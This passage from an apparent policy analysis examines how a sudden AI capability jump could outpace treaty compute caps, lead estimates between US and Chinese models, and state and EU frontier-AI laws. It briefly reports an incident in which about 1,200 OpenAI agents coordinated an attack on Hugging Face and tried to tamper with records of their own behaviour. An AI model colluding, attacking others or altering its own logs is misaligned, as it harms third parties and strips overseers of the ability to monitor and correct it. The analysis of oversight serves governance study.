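MIRI used an older estimate, that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead doubles every 4.5 months, it grows about sixfold each year, and a hundredfold margin lasts two and a half years rather than more than four. On the accelerating path, a cap ten times stricter than MIRI's would last only about two months longer. That path is far from certain, since it assumes full automation and an r well above 1, but an agreement designed for a jump has to allow for it.

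### Permitted models and portable ideas

An agreement can also fail while every training run stays below the cap. A monitored data centre could run a permitted model that does AI research, and that research could produce methods for a later violation. Scher and colleagues consider such research much harder to police than training. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for it to matter much. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so an agreement signed now would have to deal with the problem from the start.

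*Plan A* proposes developing ways to refit data centres so that they can run models but not train them. A refitted data centre could run automated researchers but not the training runs their experiments require. Small clusters elsewhere could do some of those training runs, because the MIRI draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. These restrictions would still slow research considerably if useful experiments have to be large.

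New ideas can defeat an agreement even if no chips are moved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If a hidden project with 1,000 chips learned of an equally large improvement, it could suddenly do training that had previously required 7,000, and inspectors would see no change in its electricity use.

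Deciding whether to publish research under an agreement is therefore difficult. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours openness because it would help people learn which developments are frightening and stop them. A commenter on *AI 2040* objects that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on giant data centres would achieve little. Sharing results only between Washington and Beijing wouldn't solve this because, as another participant in the discussion points out, both governments would have the algorithm and each could use it without the other knowing.

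### Leaders, followers and a ceiling

Without an agreement, efficiency gains help leaders as well as followers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, where a given level of performance becomes cheaper, from a performance effect, where a given budget buys better performance. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, partly because hardware became cheaper, and this opened the technology to many more people. But the biggest spenders can use the same improvements to train stronger models, so they tend to discover new capabilities first and stay ahead.

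The leaders' advantage could offer some protection. They may use their better models to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models, although Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology. Leaders may also keep their best methods to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

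A treaty that limits AI capability could remove lawful developers' advantage over a hidden project. Pilz and colleagues find that when performance reaches a natural ceiling, leaders gain little from further efficiency while followers catch up. A treaty ceiling would have a similar effect, but it would hold back only the lawful developers, so a hidden project could catch up and then pass them. Plan A's ceiling reduces this danger for as long as it keeps rising. If a treaty capped compute instead, lawful developers would keep improving too, but inspectors would eventually have to lower the cap to stop them from reaching the dangerous capability.

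### Would fewer chips also mean slower software?

The worked example may exaggerate the danger, because software research needs compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. If that is right, an agreement that stopped the growth of compute would slow software progress as well, and a software-only explosion couldn't happen. But this relationship is an assumption of the model, so the model isn't evidence for it. The evidence on experiments is mixed, as earlier sections explained, and a cautious government wouldn't want to rely on the relationship holding.

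This argument supports some agreements much more than others. Limits on the number of chips would reduce both the supply of automated researchers and the experiments they could run. Plan A keeps adding chips, which Tom Davidson compares to "dry tinder", according to the follow-up post, because governments could quickly redirect them to AI research if the agreement collapsed. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion prefers a version that restricts the supply of chips and accepts slower but continuing progress in algorithms, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. This personal estimate would be far too high if software could improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips.

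Much progress also improves efficiency only at large scale. Of the efficiency doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, they attributed 88% to two changes of this kind. If only the remaining 12% carried over to smaller runs, nine doublings would shrink to about one, and the dangerous capability would still need about 5×10^25 FLOP after 17 months. A 10^24 FLOP cap would then remain effective for much longer.

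That is close to the best case for a cap. The two changes also helped smaller models, though by less, and better training data has brought large gains in very small ones. A hidden project could also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one that it can lawfully use. Plan A would make its permitted models available worldwide, so it would need a way to prevent such copying.

### Lowering the caps and restricting research

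Governments could lower the cap on a schedule as software improved. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, MIRI's cap would have to fall about sixfold a year, reaching 10^22 FLOP after two and a half years. The limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one within 18 months. Soon afterwards, inspectors would need to monitor consumer computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

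A schedule also relies on a forecast, which a jump would make wrong. The MIRI draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days unless the council of member governments, initially the United States and China, extends it. This process is very fast for a treaty, but the compute needed would be halving about every two weeks near the end of the accelerating path. The technical body would learn about new methods mainly from the training runs it monitors, which wouldn't include a hidden project's.

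Even a cap lowered at exactly the right times can't make small sites easier to find. In the worked example, a 90-day run needs fewer than 100 H100s after about 32 months on the steady path and about 16 months on the accelerating one. A falling cap would therefore become unenforceable about when MIRI's fixed cap would become too high.

Limits on research could gain much more time by slowing the rate at which the margin shrinks. If they cut software progress to a quarter of its recent pace, a hundredfold margin would last about ten years. The MIRI draft would ban or control work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

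To enforce the limits, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Dangerous knowledge has been controlled before. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists themselves agreed not to do certain dangerous DNA experiments.

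Automation makes these precedents less useful. Inspectors can keep track of a few hundred experts, but a hidden site with a capable model could replace those experts with thousands of copies. Research limits would have to start before cheaters obtained such a model, and companies would have to protect their models from theft. The limits also have serious drawbacks. One Plan A author argues in the online discussion that restricting what researchers may tell each other would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Astral Codex Ten suggests that some easy measures could slow algorithmic progress, but that stopping it entirely could require interventions that seem authoritarian.

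### Which agreements would last?

An agreement that combines limits on chips, monitoring of what models do and restrictions on research could plausibly last a decade if software progress stayed slow. Plan A's figure of more than a decade for a hidden project also depends on slow software progress. A treaty with only a fixed or falling cap would last perhaps two to three years at the recent pace of software progress, and less than a year and a half on the accelerating path. It could still be worth having if governments used the time to build something stronger, but not if they treated it as permanent.

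Switching chips off would be the crudest but most reliable measure in a jump, because better algorithms can't make an idle chip more dangerous. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't confirm what they are doing, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Hidden chips would remain a threat, however, and the threat would grow if the people who had them also had a model good enough to continue the research.

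Most of the technical layers would be ready too late if governments began work on them during a jump. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, and Scher and colleagues expect secure controls inside chips to take two to five years. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to declare and consolidate their chips, which is fast enough even for the accelerating path. But countries would have to agree on the treaty first, and the START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

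An agreement's start date may therefore matter more than its exact cap. A member of the Plan A team thinks hidden projects would be manageable if the agreement began a year before AI could replace a leading company's programmers, and much more worrying if it began at that point or later. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, so by that forecast the safer start date may already have passed.

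## What would a jump do to estimates of who is ahead?

Before agreeing to slow down, a company or government will want to know how far behind its rivals are. In 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. A jump would make such figures unreliable, because the real gap could grow tenfold while the published figure stayed the same, or a theft could close it overnight.

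### Measuring a lead in months

The usual way to measure a lag is to find the date when the leader was as good as the follower is now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

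The result depends on which dates count. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had offered paid access to the model since 23 October. Measured from that day, Moonshot's lag behind Fable 5.1 was only 52 days.

Epoch AI measures how far the best open models are behind the best closed ones and averages the lag over every day in a period. Between January and late May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's general index. This is by a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

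Some reports give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on where the scale has its zero. For example, 10°C is 50% lower than 20°C on the Celsius scale but only about 3% lower on the Kelvin scale. Epoch's 8 points were only about 5% of the leading score but still represented months of work.

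### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained its model for them. *How far behind are open models* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Estimates of the lag based on public tests are therefore probably too low.

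In September, Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). Raschka's more recent figure, from December, implies a lead of about three months, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
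| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter test |
| Volz and Metz, September 2026 | China and the United States, expert estimates | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 93 days |

The eight-month and three-month figures come from different tests, so the fall from one to the other doesn't prove that China is catching up. The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and open models about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. AISI concluded that the cybersecurity gap had stayed roughly the same since July,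 when it was four to seven months.

Forecasts of when the gap will close have been no more accurate than other AI forecasts. In *Prediction*, Dborin expected a frontier open model to come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

### What a month of lead is worth

A lead in months represents more capability when the leader moves faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. That lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If closed models improved ten times as fast, a 4.4-month lag would contain eight doublings, and the ratio would be 256.

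A four-month lead at ten times today's pace equals 40 months of progress at today's pace. Ord warns that self-improving AI could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The published lag would be slow to reflect a jump. Suppose a follower is four months behind and continues at today's pace, while the leader suddenly becomes ten times as fast.

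| Months since the leader sped up | Published lag (months) | Real gap (months of today's progress) | Apparent gap if the leader releases nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0 |

For the first four months after the leader speeds up, the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed before the speedup. The published lag therefore stays at four months while the real gap grows tenfold. The follower might also speed up once its own models were good enough to automate research. If it followed the leader's path four months later, the published lag would stay at four months and the real gap would stop growing at 40 months.

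This problem already exists on a smaller scale. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had meanwhile scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not measure that nine-point gap. Anyone watching for a jump should therefore track the score gap as well as the lag, and Epoch publishes both.

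Even the difference in scores is misleading if the leader keeps its new models for internal use, because outsiders would then compare the follower's newest model with the leader's old one. In the last column of the table, the follower seems to have caught up after four months, but it is actually behind by 40 months of progress at today's pace.

Old tests can also hide a new lead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* rescales scores so that the best result of each generation of models is 100. By this measure, the open model DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1 in December 2024, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning models three months earlier, so DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with a kind of model that was no longer the best.

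### Copying, theft and a follower's own jump

Estimates can also overstate a lead, because it can disappear much faster than the leader built it. The mildest cause is distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation may copy some skills better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best recent models in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference.

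A follower can distil only a model it can use, so distillation would do little to close a gap created by unreleased models. Leaders can also make distillation harder. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Theft would work against unreleased models too. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. Stealing the weights would erase a lead of any size, because the thief could run the model at once. If it stole only the recipe, it would still have to train the model. If training took three months while the leader continued at ten times today's pace, the thief would end up behind by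 as much progress as now takes 30 months.

Stolen weights don't come with chips, and Volz and Metz call chips America's one undeniable advantage. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, so the leader might soon pull ahead again. A theft would do the most damage while the leader was pausing for safety, because the leader would not be making the progress it needed to rebuild its lead.

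A follower can also jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index that Willison quotes, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open model had come so close to the frontier on that index. This was probably ordinary progress, but a new training method could take a follower much further in one release. If a follower four months behind made a year's progress at once, it would lead by eight months. The leader might not notice, because followers also have unreleased models.

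### Decisions that depend on the lead

The most direct use of the estimate is to decide how long a leader can stop before the follower catches up. If the leader stops completely, that time is the real gap divided by the follower's pace. With a gap of four months, the leader has four months if the follower stays at today's pace, but only 12 days if the follower becomes ten times as fast. After the jump in the table, the gap is 40 months, so the leader has more than three years if the follower is still at today's pace and four months if it is ten times as fast. The published lag is four months in all four cases, so a leader can't use it to work out whether it has days or years.

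Suppose a company believes it is eight months ahead and stops for six months to improve its safeguards. If it is really three months ahead, it will be three months behind when it resumes, and the new leader may be less careful. If it instead believes that an eight-month lead is only three, it will give up as much as five months of safety work that it could have done without falling behind. This matters in practice because one of Anthropic's remaining policy commitments to delay applies only when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and a jump would make such evidence hard to get.

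Rivals have to estimate the leader's position for themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that this prospect could lead rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A rival that overestimates the lead may therefore attack or sabotage data centres to prevent a defeat that would not have happened. If it underestimates the lead, it may see no reason to negotiate until it is too weak to bargain.

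The leader's government can misjudge the gap as well. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes how China's advances had put pressure on American companies by July and left Washington with a major decision about the direction of its AI policy. If Washington underestimates its lead, it may reject a slowdown it could safely accept. If it overestimates its lead, it may reject an agreement because it expects to win without one, or agree to a pause that a rival can secretly use to overtake it.

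Defenders also use the gap to plan. AISI treats the lag in cybersecurity as advance notice of when anyone will be able to download abilities that only closed models have now, without the closed models' protections. Defenders will fix their software too late if they overestimate the lag, and may rush out repairs that cause new faults if they underestimate it. During a jump, they might still get four to seven months' notice, but they would have to prepare for several years' worth of new abilities in that time.

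A leader could try to correct a rival's estimate by revealing what its internal models can do. This would help if the rival had overestimated the lead. But if the leader were 40 months ahead at today's rate of progress, revealing this could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

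## Could laws and regulators respond in time?

Outsiders can't see a jump inside a company unless the company tells them, but a law can require it to. California and the European Union already require some reporting on the most powerful models, and New York will from January 2027. None of these laws makes a company report how much automation is speeding up its research. A new law takes about a year at best. That might be soon enough if legislators started before a jump, but it would probably be too late if they waited for proof of one.

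### What the three laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and manage catastrophic risks, which gives their own promises some legal force. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

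In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that made New York's RAISE Act very similar to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with the state.

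The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
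| Compute line | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Regular reports on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company chooses | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | No separate report |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
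| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Internal deployment | Covered in part | Covered in part | Disputed |

California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Neither state law lets officials stop a company from using a model because it is dangerous.

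The compute thresholds may also miss the most important models, since better software lets a company train an equally capable model with less compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. A company whose research became five times as fast would have nothing to report under these definitions unless it also judged that one of these risks had grown.

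Even an alarming event may not qualify as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of their own behaviour. The attack caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attempted tampering arguably meets that test, but a company could dispute this.

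### Models that never leave the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three ways a model used only inside a company can escape oversight. The law may not clearly cover it, the model may change between assessments, and regulators may not know it exists.

Both state laws require a company's framework to describe how it reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The regular summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, extensive or not. However, they contain only the company's conclusions, without the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check those conclusions.

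Changes between assessments would matter most during a capability jump. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. In the earlier worked example, where progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months, software quality rises more than tenfold in the last three months, so two consecutive summaries could describe very different systems.

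It is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal models, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which examines four ways it could. The most direct is that the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify. The Act is harder to apply to an American company that uses its research model only in California. The company could argue that this is not use in the Union, and regulators might then have to show that the model's output was used there.

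The EU code comes closest to addressing automated research. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. According to Pistillo, signatories' model reports must also describe their plans to develop each model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. But Kwon and Casper note that a company must submit this detailed report only when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of any serious incidents.

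Regulators also have trouble using their powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which companies had a powerful model. New York's register will identify which companies to ask, but not what models they have. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving outsiders access, so a company could use a model internally for years without facing the ban.

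Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The researchers most likely to notice a sudden acceleration often do other work and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### How long a law takes

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the dates for SB 53, and BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) gives the dates for the original New York bill.

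| Law | Introduced | Signed or adopted | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 21 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 51 months |

The work behind SB 53 took more than 12 months. The bill followed a stricter one, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The EU Act also covers far more than frontier models, and the European Commission (2025) did not expect all of it to apply until August 2027.

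In the 17-month example, a law that moved as quickly as SB 53 could take effect in time if legislators introduced it on the first day. Software quality would then be about 12 times its starting level and progress 2.6 times as fast as at the start, with most of the acceleration still ahead. But if legislators waited until the pace of progress had visibly doubled, in the tenth month, the law would take effect about 21 months from the start, four months after progress had passed ten times its starting pace.

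The example starts when AI has fully automated AI research, so legislators also have the time before then. A bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in January 2028. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for AI that can replace a company's researchers range from February 2027 to mid-2028. On those forecasts, the law would take effect between six months before full automation and 11 months after it. In the faster version of the example, where all nine doublings take less than four months, only a law already in force would help.

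### Congress and the states

Federal law could override the state laws before a jump happens, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so Congress or the courts would have to do that.

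Two draft bills in 2026 would have had Congress regulate AI in place of the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It would override state laws for three years, more than twice as long as the 17-month example, so states could be unable to respond for the whole of a jump. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override the states, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. If that blocking power covered only public releases, it would have the same weakness as the 2025 bill.

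*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, December 2026) still described American AI law as a patchwork. Smith thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argues that the list of traits is broad enough to criminalise today's AI. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

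The narrower ban targets the feedback loop directly, unlike a compute threshold, but it would be hard to define. Banning all AI help with AI research would outlaw normal work at every leading company, while banning only research with no human involvement would allow almost all of the acceleration. A company could comply with the second rule by having someone approve decisions they didn't understand. A workable version would probably have to limit specific steps, such as letting AI start large training runs without approval.

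### Powers granted in advance

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures before an intelligence explosion and activate them as evidence appears. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies would be among the first affected.

They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how far companies have automated research and how fast their AI is improving. The reports would also show how companies divide their research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. That information would help show whether a shortage of chips can stop an acceleration. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose AI is best at AI research, so they could cover a model even if its training used little compute.

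Governments could also require outside tests before a company uses a model internally, or station auditors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor who saw the research every day could notice a change weeks before the next written report, but would need the expertise to recognise it and the independence to report it.

For emergencies, Chan and colleagues suggest written response plans, war games, and arrangements with data-centre operators to pause particular research workloads. They also suggest that governments use AI to speed up their own work. This could shorten the time it takes to draft a rule, but not the votes and court cases that make it legitimate.

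Officials could misuse these emergency powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The government could then gain privileged access to the most capable AI in the world, just when AI was weakening other checks on government power. An emergency power should therefore apply to all companies that meet the same test, expire quickly unless the legislature renews it, and be open to challenge in court.

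False alarms are also likely. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace varied so much with the method that a legal trigger set at a doubled pace could be set off by mistake or miss a real doubling. A company mistakenly ordered to pause for 30 days would lose a month of research and part of its lead. If progress were ten times as fast as today, the same pause would delay ten months' worth of progress at today's pace. That difference favours acting on incomplete evidence, but a government that paused research by mistake several times would soon lose the support it needed for a real emergency. Weak evidence is enough to justify an inspection or a demand for documents, but an order to stop work should require stronger evidence.

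### What governments can do in weeks

Governments can sometimes respond quickly without new legislation. *Week of 2026-06-07* (2026), a personal blog's news summary, notes that a White House executive order on frontier models was still a draft in May and had been signed by early June. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a US export-control rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments.

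Emergency powers can also apply to American developers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the requirement, about a quarter of the time SB 53 took. That is fast enough for most scenarios of a sudden capability jump.

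An executive order can impose requirements on companies only where existing laws allow, and a president can quickly cancel the order, as President Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. Export controls can slow a foreign rival but don't stop an American company from automating its own research.

Officials also need to know when to use fast powers. METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold came out 83 days after the company's August report. Officials relying on public reports would have waited longer for that warning than the White House took to turn its draft into an order.

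## Would these safeguards fail together?

A capability jump would probably defeat most of the four safeguards, but not all at once. In the 17-month example, they fall behind over more than a year, starting with those that governments still have to build. If the same acceleration took only four months, almost all of them would be too slow from the start.

### What the safeguards have in common

Each safeguard depends on an assumption about the pace of AI progress that a sudden jump would make false. For capability thresholds, the assumption is that staff can finish testing one model before a much more dangerous one is ready. For caps on training runs, it is that the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls slowly. Lead estimates are based on a month of lead being worth about the same amount of capability each year, and legislators assume they will see a danger at least a year before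 they need a law against it.

The safeguards also depend on information that AI companies hold. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the data needed to detect an intelligence explosion will exist only inside those companies. If a company underestimates how much its AI research is speeding up, its safety staff, its regulator and a foreign analyst may all make the same mistake. Chip counts are a partial exception because inspectors can find a large data centre without its owner's help.

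Finally, every safeguard depends on people to carry out some of its steps. Executives approve risk reports, inspectors interview staff, and legislators vote. This work doesn't get much faster when AI improves faster. Reviewers of Anthropic's August report, for example, had 186 pages to read, according to ai.rud.is. Chan and colleagues warn that people could also lose the expertise to find and fix problems as they do less of the research.

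Nuclear engineers try to avoid this kind of overlap. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows their principle that layers of protection must be independent of each other.

Methods for making the models themselves safe have a similar problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such methods with seven conditions that could make them fail. One of these conditions, extreme or sudden growth in capability, threatens four of the methods and possibly a fifth. Two of the four use a weaker AI system to help train a stronger one, so a large jump between generations could leave the weaker system unable to judge its successor. The other two rely on human judgement, which would fail once AI became capable enough, even if it got there slowly. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it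 suggests that a jump could weaken technical protections while the outside safeguards were falling behind.

### A calendar of response times

In the worked example, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months. During a six-month review that begins at the start, it doubles about 1.4 times, a 2.6-fold improvement. During one that begins in month 11, it doubles about 5.1 times, a 35-fold improvement.

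We assume a response comes too late if software efficiency more than quadruples before it is complete. After a fourfold gain, the same chips could run four times as many AI researchers, so findings about the earlier systems would be a poor guide to the current ones. In the table, we apply this test to the response times from earlier sections.

| Response | Time needed | Last month it could start | Doublings if it starts in month 11 |
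|---|---|---|---|
| Develop monitoring equipment for a chip agreement | 1–2 years | Already too late at the start | Not finished by month 17 |
| Pass a new law as fast as California passed SB 53 | 12 months | Already too late at the start | Not finished by month 17 |
| Complete Anthropic's longest risk-report cycle | 6 months | 4 | 5.1 |
| See a leader's acceleration in a published four-month lag | 4 months | 9 | 2.6 |
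| Declare and consolidate chips under MIRI's draft treaty | 120 days | 9 | 2.5 |
| Impose emergency reporting under existing powers | 90 days | 11 | 1.7 |
| Publish Anthropic's analysis of a riskier internal model | 30 days | 16 | 0.5 |

The fourfold limit is a choice, but the order in which the safeguards fail doesn't depend on it. With a sixteenfold limit, the six-month cycle would keep up until month 9, and a new law would be in time only if legislators introduced it in the first month.

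A new law fails the fourfold test even without a jump, because software quality already rises about sixfold a year. The acceleration matters more for the quicker responses, which would all pass the test at today's pace.

Preparation makes a large difference. Emergency reporting could start 11 months into the example and still be in time, but only because the legal power already exists. A training cap with a hundredfold margin would last about 16 months if it were already in force.

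A shorter jump brings the failures closer together. In the faster version of the example, where all nine doublings take less than four months, every response in the table except the 30-day analysis would be too slow from the first day. The 30-day analysis would fall behind during the second month.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose each of the four safeguards fails 20% of the time, a number invented to show the arithmetic. If the failures are independent, all four fail together 0.16% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or about one time in 600.

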